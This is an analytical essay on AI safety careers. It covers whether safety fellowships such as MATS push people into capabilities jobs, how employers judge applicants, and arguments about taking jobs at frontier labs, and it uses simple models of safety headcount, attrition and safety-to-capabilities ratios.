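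Training can also lead someone into capabilities work without giving them a credential. In the same comments, a volunteer described helping with workshops in 2018–2020 that recruited for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety nonprofit. The participant whose plans the workshops most obviously changed had not worked in machine learning before. A few months later, that person quit their job to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and was still doing so years afterwards. A workshop conversation is unlikely to have impressed OpenAI's recruiters, but it seems to have interested the person in AI at a time when OpenAI was hiring.

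### What employers look for

In its 2025 interviews with safety employers, MATS found that the strongest evidence in an applicant's favour was having worked directly with the employer, or with a colleague whose judgement the employer trusted. This counted for more than credentials, job interviews or publications. Employers said that hiring mistakes are damaging because they have too few senior staff to supervise weak recruits. Ordinary academic references don't help much because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

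A fellowship therefore serves partly as a long trial in which employers can assess a researcher. Some employers found even three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. They also asked for standard reports from mentors, with separate judgements of research taste (the ability to choose promising questions), speed, communication and independence. Those judgements might overlap, however. When MATS analysed mentors' existing ratings, a single factor explained 60–70% of the variation, which suggests that a mentor who likes a fellow's work tends to score everything highly.

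If capabilities recruiters also rely on references, the value of a safety fellowship to them depends on who the mentor is. A pretraining manager at OpenAI may never have heard of a respected researcher at a small nonprofit, but will probably listen to an OpenAI colleague. Fellowships with mentors at labs would then help most in getting capabilities jobs. This is a guess, because the interviews were mostly about safety jobs and didn't cover how capabilities teams judge former fellows.

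Advertisements for capabilities jobs emphasize engineering. A 12-week fellowship counts for little toward the years of experience Google DeepMind requires. But OpenAI asks for reinforcement learning experience in some safety jobs and some capabilities jobs, so someone who gained it in a safety job could apply for either. When such a person moves to capabilities work, skill is a simpler explanation than signalling, although a recruiter may value both.

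Trusted references may become even more valuable as AI systems take over more programming. Employers told MATS that within two to five years they expected to need fewer junior staff for technical tasks and more people with good judgement, which is harder to test than coding.

### Capabilities jobs as preparation for safety work

Some people do the reverse, taking capabilities jobs to gain skills or influence for safety work later. The MATS interviews contain some evidence that this experience is useful. Frontier labs separate safety research from building safeguards into products, where an engineer has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Outsiders can't practise this product work, and labs fill such posts largely from their own engineering staff. Some capabilities and product engineers must therefore be moving into safety work, though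 the labs don't publish how many.

80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should take jobs that advance capabilities, and 11 answered. It had chosen people with a range of views, so the number on each side means little and their reasons are more useful.

Those in favour mostly argued that one junior employee makes little difference to the speed of AI progress but can learn a great deal. One expert compared one extra researcher with the roughly 6,000 authors at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, a leading AI conference. The same expert thought that safety researchers do much of their good by influencing colleagues, and that "non-safety" teams will eventually have to apply what safety researchers discover. Another advised people to spend at least 95% of their time doing the job well and the rest questioning the company's decisions, because managers listen to criticism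 from high performers.

Even experts who support taking capabilities jobs set limits. One favoured junior jobs for learning but not for influence, which they thought required a very senior post. Another warned against jobs that speed up a lab without teaching anything useful for safety, such as raising money or creating excitement about its results. A third would avoid work on making large models more efficient to train, even where it would help a career, unless it clearly benefited alignment or came with careful precautions.

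The opponents answered that safety research needs time more than anything else. One imagined a problem that would take 20 years to solve without very advanced AI to study, and 10 years with it. If disaster would follow only five years after such AI was built, researchers would have to start well before it arrived, and speeding up its arrival would take away time they couldn't recover. Another argued that talented people should count their choice twice, since joining safety instead of capabilities adds talent to one field and keeps it from the other.

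Much of the disagreement is about how much one person matters. The figure of 1 in 6,000 is probably too low for someone on a frontier lab's pretraining team, because these teams are small and have far more computing power than most conference authors. But the lab would usually have hired somebody else, so the person's effect is only the difference between them and the next candidate. That difference is small for most junior engineers but could be large for an exceptional researcher. The advice to gain experience at a lab is therefore safest for people who are easy to replace.

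In June 2023, 80,000 Hours' review *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* described the labs as among the best places to gain career capital specific to AI. 80,000 Hours revised the review in May 2024 because the previous year's events had made it more concerned about people working there. It still thinks a lab job is the best option for some people, but warns that some roles may be extremely harmful and that readers should be willing to leave.

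### The case for staying away, and the reply

Some critics advise engineers never to join a frontier lab, even to do safety research. They think the labs use most safety work to justify building larger models, and that commercial pressure gradually changes what employees believe. They also reject the argument that engineers should join to build skills. In their view, the labs are so selective that anyone they hire for research could already do good research elsewhere, and high turnover and scarce mentoring make the labs poor places to learn.

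The point about selectivity is convincing for researchers but less so for engineers, because labs want experience with large production systems for some safety roles. An engineer can get part of that experience at an ordinary software company, though, without advancing frontier AI. Two of the experts 80,000 Hours consulted thought jobs away from the frontier were acceptable for this reason.

Defenders of lab jobs reply that capabilities teams will exist whatever concerned people do. If the most worried employees leave, those who remain are less worried on average, and each departure makes staying more uncomfortable for the next worried person. Suppose 20 people in a team of 100 are very concerned about safety. If 10 of them leave and only one of the 10 replacements is equally concerned, the team will have 11 such people.

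This matters only if the 20 were changing decisions. Critics point to the failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023 and doubt that a junior employee could do what board members could not. Defenders answer that colleagues who work together every day may influence a company's culture more than directors who seldom visit. They also value having someone inside who could warn the public. Critics expect labs to keep their most sensitive secrets among senior staff, and note that a whistleblower usually gets only one chance and may wait too long for unmistakable evidence. One former whistleblower from the media industry expected lab jobs to turn more people into enthusiasts than into whistleblowers, though nobody has counted either group.

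### Do they move to safety later?

Nobody appears to have tracked a group of people who took capabilities jobs to prepare for safety work, so the evidence consists of individual cases. MATS staff have mentioned one former fellow who joined a lab's capabilities team and transferred to safety projects as soon as they could. Irving and Hilton both did capabilities work before safety research, but it is unclear whether either planned the switch in advance. People who meant to switch and never did are much harder to find, because they look like any other capabilities engineer.

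80,000 Hours published advice on sticking to such a plan, including staying friends with people who worry about AI and avoiding a lifestyle that depends on a lab salary. The labs' equity grants make the second harder to follow.

The plan can make sense even if many people never switch. Suppose an engineer could do safety work now, or spend three years in a capabilities job and then be twice as effective in safety. If her work can affect how AI turns out for another 13 years, going straight into safety gives 13 years of work. The detour gives the equivalent of 20 years if she switches and nothing if she doesn't, so it is better only if her chance of switching is above 13/20, or 65%. The last column of the table covers the case where she has only a 50% chance of getting a safety job now and would otherwise do work unrelated to AI.

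| Years in which her work can matter | Chance of switching needed if she can get a safety job now | Chance needed if she has a 50% chance of getting one |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 65% | 33% |
| 8 | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | Over 100% | 63% |

With only five years left, someone who can already get a safety job should take it. If she spent three years on capabilities first, her remaining two years in safety, even at double effectiveness, would equal only four years of safety work. Starting in capabilities looks better for the many applicants whom safety employers reject. These figures are invented, and if she did harm by speeding up capabilities, she would need a higher chance of switching to safety for starting there to be worthwhile.

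## Whether losses to capabilities work shrink the safety field

The safety field has kept growing despite its losses to capabilities work, and its technical side roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. The frontier labs have grown faster, so safety has probably become a smaller share of the AI industry. Departures explain little of that decline, because the labs' hiring would have outpaced the field even if every safety researcher had stayed.

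### How many people work on safety

An independent researcher counted about 400 full-time equivalents in the AI safety field in 2022, with 300 in technical work and 100 in governance, policy or advocacy. By September 2025, the researcher's count had risen to about 1,100, with 600 in technical work. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that a few dozen people worked full-time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand did in 2025.

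Going from 300 to 600 in three years is growth of 26% a year. The researcher also fitted a curve to the years since 2010 and got 21%, but this is probably too low because the calculation uses each organisation's 2025 staff for every year since its founding. It therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, six years before its AGI safety team existed, and leaves out any growth within an organisation, such as from 5 people to 50.

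The totals are rough too, because the researcher guessed the size of each organisation from its website, LinkedIn and its publications. Someone at one university centre put its technical staff at 18 rather than the 10 listed, and someone at another institute thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed people worked on relevant topics.

Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's 2026 column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reports roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The count covers only the labs.

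| Count | Date | Safety staff | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 2017 | A few dozen | Whole field |
| Independent researcher | 2022 | 400, including 300 technical | Whole field |
| Independent researcher | September 2025 | 1,100, including 600 technical | Whole field |
| Olson | March 2026 | 373 | Four labs |

The independent researcher listed 25 people at OpenAI, an eighth of Olson's figure, and 105 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. Using Olson's numbers for those three labs would raise the 2025 total to nearly 1,400. Hiring between the two dates may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from different definitions, and Mentat points out that the column's definition is unclear.

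Both counts also miss people who study safety without belonging to a safety team or organisation. Another project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences had accepted since 2019. It found 999 safety papers in 2026. Only 150 of the 954 with retrievable full text had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the project's list.

### Whether safety's share has grown

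Those conference papers are the best evidence that safety's share of research has grown. Safety work rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. One commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* objected to this measure because frontier labs rarely publish work that improves their best models. But unpublished work can't explain most of the rise. Even if the labs had withheld as many capabilities papers in 2026 as the conferences accepted in total, safety's share would have been about 4%, more than ten times its share in 2019.

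Staff numbers suggest that AI companies are growing faster than the safety field. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that frontier companies had been growing two- to threefold each year, while the number of researchers MATS put to work grew by only 25%. He described his post as hot takes with less support than he would like, but 80,000 Hours also thinks the AI industry is growing faster, in both staff and funding.

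If the safety field grows by 26% a year and the labs by 78%, the number of safety researchers per lab employee falls by 29% a year. If the field loses 5% of its people to capabilities work each year, keeping them all would raise its growth to 31% but only slow this decline to 26% a year.

Many lab employees work on neither safety nor capabilities, so Olson's 3.4% understates safety's share of research. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs had grown to 31% of Anthropic's open posts and 28% of OpenAI's. The 373 safety staff would make up 13% of safety and capabilities staff combined if 2,500 of the 11,000 employees worked on capabilities, and 7% if 5,000 did. The labs don't publish how many do, so outsiders can't tell whether safety's share of researchers has fallen as fast as its share of all staff.

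### A simple model of losses

Suppose the field has 1,000 safety researchers and gains 200 newcomers a year. If a fraction *a* of the researchers leave each year, next year's number is:

S(next year) = S + 200 − aS

If a field of 1,000 researchers gains 200 people a year and loses 5% of its members annually, 50 leave in the first year and the field grows to 1,150. If it loses 15%, 150 leave and it grows to 1,050. More people leave each year as the field grows, until departures equal the 200 arrivals and growth stops. This happens at 200/0.05 = 4,000 researchers with a 5% loss and at 200/0.15 ≈ 1,333 with a 15% loss.

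| Annual loss | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Growth stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,150 | 1,679 | 2,204 | 4,000 |
| 15% | 1,050 | 1,185 | 1,268 | 1,333 |

So the field can grow every year and still end up at a third of the size it could have reached. It would shrink straight away only if more than 20% left each year. The loss rate includes departures for any reason. If 5% retire or change careers each year and another 10% go into capabilities work, the capabilities losses alone lower the limit from 4,000 to 1,333.

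The limit depends on the number of newcomers staying at 200, but a larger field can train more people. If newcomers always equalled 20% of existing researchers, the field would keep growing by 15% a year at the lower loss rate and 5% at the higher one. After ten years, it would have about 4,050 or 1,630 people, respectively.

The number of jobs may limit the field's size more than the supply of newcomers does. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support people entering the field, estimate that fellowships will train about 2,000 safety researchers in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. That is more than three times the number of technical staff in the 2025 count, and safety employers can't hire them all. When a junior researcher leaves for a capabilities team, one of the many rejected applicants can take the post, and the headcount stays the same. The field loses the difference in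 ability between the two people, plus the work missed while the post was empty.

### Why senior departures cost more

That difference can be large for senior posts. 80,000 Hours says that some safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants but few who have what the employer needs, and that those few tend to get several offers. The best candidate is often much better than the next. 80,000 Hours also describes talent as heavy-tailed, meaning that top performers get much more done than their colleagues.

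Suppose the best 100 of 1,000 researchers do half of the field's useful work. Each of them then does nine times as much as each of the other 900. If 20 of the 100 leave, the field loses 10% of its output, compared with about 1% if 20 of the others leave. A headcount would show a 2% loss in either case.

Senior people also train newcomers. Suppose 100 senior researchers each bring two newcomers into the field every year, which accounts for the model's 200 newcomers a year. If 20 of the seniors leave and nobody takes over their supervision, the field gains only 160 newcomers a year, and with a 5% loss rate its eventual size falls from 4,000 to 3,200. If it takes five years to develop replacements, the field gains 200 fewer newcomers over that period. Some of those 200 would find supervisors elsewhere, so the shortfall would be smaller, but it could still be several times the number of seniors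 who left.

If the labs' largest offers mainly draw away senior researchers, losing 2% of the field could do more damage than losing 5% spread evenly across it. None of the available counts separates senior from junior researchers, so they would not show this.

### The argument from ratios

Defenders of training programmes say the programmes can help even if some trainees go into capabilities work. In 2023 MATS argued that one more typical MATS researcher working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more typical capabilities researchers, because safety had more easy discoveries left to make and most capabilities researchers worked on things like image generation that had little to do with the danger. MATS thought a cohort was very unlikely to produce as many as one to five capabilities researchers, but said that if one did, the benefit from the other trainees would far outweigh the harm.

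One supporter of this view used invented numbers to show how a training programme could lose half its trainees to capabilities work and still lower the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers. Suppose the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10 to 1. If a programme trains 1,000 more people and half go into each kind of work, there will be 10,500 capabilities researchers and 1,500 safety researchers, a ratio of 7 to 1.

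The result follows from a general rule. Let C and S be the existing numbers of capabilities and safety researchers, and c and s the numbers a programme adds. Safety gains ground if:

(S + s) / (C + c) > S / C

Multiplying out gives CS + Cs > CS + cS, which simplifies to:

s / c > S / C

The ratio therefore improves whenever the programme adds more safety researchers per capabilities researcher than the world already has. In the example, the world has one safety researcher for every ten capabilities researchers, so a programme that sent 50 trainees into safety and 450 into capabilities, or one for every nine, would still improve the ratio. Among MATS alumni, a reported 8 work in safety for each 1 in capabilities, which is 80 times the world's ratio in the example.

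This test is easy to pass, and it gets easier as safety researchers become rarer. If there were only 100 of them, one person joining safety for every 100 joining capabilities would be enough.

As with the survey results, c and s should include only people whose careers the programme changed. MATS thought that most of its trainees would have worked in AI anyway, since the typical trainee was a graduate student in a technical subject and only 10% were undergraduates. Both c and s could therefore be well below the number of trainees who end up in each kind of work.

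The rule doesn't justify losing existing staff, because each safety researcher who moves to a capabilities team lowers the number of safety researchers (S) by one and raises the number of capabilities researchers (C) by one, which always makes the ratio worse.

### When the ratio is the wrong measure

In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, a critic objected to treating safety as a race against the labs. Kidd replied that the race was to reduce the performance lost to safety at every stage of AI development. Whether the ratio matters depends on how safety research makes progress.

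Suppose dangerous AI will arrive after 100,000 person-years of capabilities work. With 10,000 capabilities researchers, this takes 10 years, during which 1,000 safety researchers do 10,000 person-years of work. After the programme in the example, 10,500 capabilities researchers take about 9.5 years, and 1,500 safety researchers do about 14,300 person-years. The total safety work done before dangerous AI arrives is 100,000 × S/C person-years, so it depends only on the ratio of safety researchers (S) to capabilities researchers (C). This ratio is the right measure if safety researchers can divide the work among themselves.

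Extra safety researchers can't make up for lost time if some steps in the research must follow one another. A problem that takes 10 years however many people work on it would have been solved just in time without the programme. With the programme, dangerous AI arrives almost six months earlier, and the extra 4,300 person-years don't help. MATS said it was trying to do as much safety research in parallel as was prudent, and that slower, step-by-step research would make more sense if there were more time. People who expect dangerous AI soon therefore have a reason to accept some added capabilities researchers, provided the safety problems they care about can be split up.

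The example probably exaggerates how much 500 extra capabilities researchers would speed up progress. Frontier labs are short of computing power, so a 5% increase in researchers should raise the pace of progress by less than 5%. But a few people can have an enormous effect, which headcounts don't reflect. Some critics think that early efforts to interest people in AI risk helped lead to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and may have done more harm than good. A grantmaker who funds such programmes answered that anyone who blames them for the labs should also credit them with the whole movement to prevent AI catastrophes. She also expected their effect on the pace of AI to be much smaller in future, because AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere.

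Another objection is that some safety work itself speeds up capabilities, as critics said of RLHF. One participant in the debate argued that work that makes today's models behave well but would fail on far more powerful ones should count as capabilities work. Reclassifying 200 of the example's 500 new safety researchers would give 10,700 capabilities researchers and 1,300 safety researchers, or 8.2 to 1, which is still better than 10 to 1. The programme would make the ratio worse only if about 410 or more of the 500 were doing capabilities work.

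Critics and defenders also disagree about which work belongs in that group. The critic of Kidd's post expected many young AI safety founders to build training environments that they call safety work but that mostly make models more capable. Kidd knew of only two such companies from the safety field, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. The critic predicted more, since selling these environments had only recently become very profitable. Another commenter thought that well-designed environments would make the world safer on balance, because deliberate deception is easier to notice when models lie less often.

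### How many capabilities researchers cancel out one safety researcher

The argument can do without ratios. Let v be the benefit of one more safety researcher and h the harm done by one more capabilities researcher. A programme does more good than harm if s × v is greater than c × h, or:

s / c > h / v

The right-hand side is the break-even figure. People have proposed very different values for it.

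| Break-even, safety to capabilities | Origin | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, up to 1 to 10 | MATS, 2023 | Most capabilities work has little bearing on the danger, and safety has easier discoveries left |
| 1 to 10 | The ratio example | There are ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, and only the ratio matters |
| 1 to 100 | A commenter who appeared to work at MATS, 2026 | One more capabilities researcher does very little harm compared with the good of one more safety researcher |

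The commenter gave no calculation for 1 to 100, and said that 1 to 10 wasn't crazy either. The 1 to 100 figure could follow from 1 to 10 if scarce computing power meant that an extra capabilities researcher sped up progress only a tenth as much as an average one. It would also follow from the ratio rule if there were 100,000 relevant capabilities researchers instead of 10,000.

All these figures are for typical researchers, and former safety trainees in capabilities jobs may not be typical. At least two MATS alumni who reported capabilities jobs worked on pretraining at Anthropic, which is far more relevant to frontier AI than image generation is. The harm from work like theirs could be several times the average.

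MATS would still do more good than harm under most assumptions. If it produces eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, its net effect is harmful only if that one person does more harm than the eight do good. Kidd's own estimate is that about 2% of alumni work on capabilities at frontier labs, in which case each could do even more harm without making the net effect negative. But some critics think that safety research at the labs achieves nothing or makes things worse by reassuring the public. If safety researchers' work has zero or negative value, no number of them can make up for the harm done by a single capabilities researcher.

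The assumptions used to defend training programmes also make it worse to lose established safety researchers. When one moves to capabilities work and nobody replaces them, the world loses the value of their safety work (v) and suffers the harm of their capabilities work (h). If the break-even ratio is 1 safety researcher to 10 capabilities researchers, that is as bad as 11 new people joining capabilities teams. At 1 to 100, it is as bad as 101. Someone who accepts the 1 to 100 ratio can worry less about where trainees end up, but has a stronger reason to spend money on keeping experienced safety researchers.
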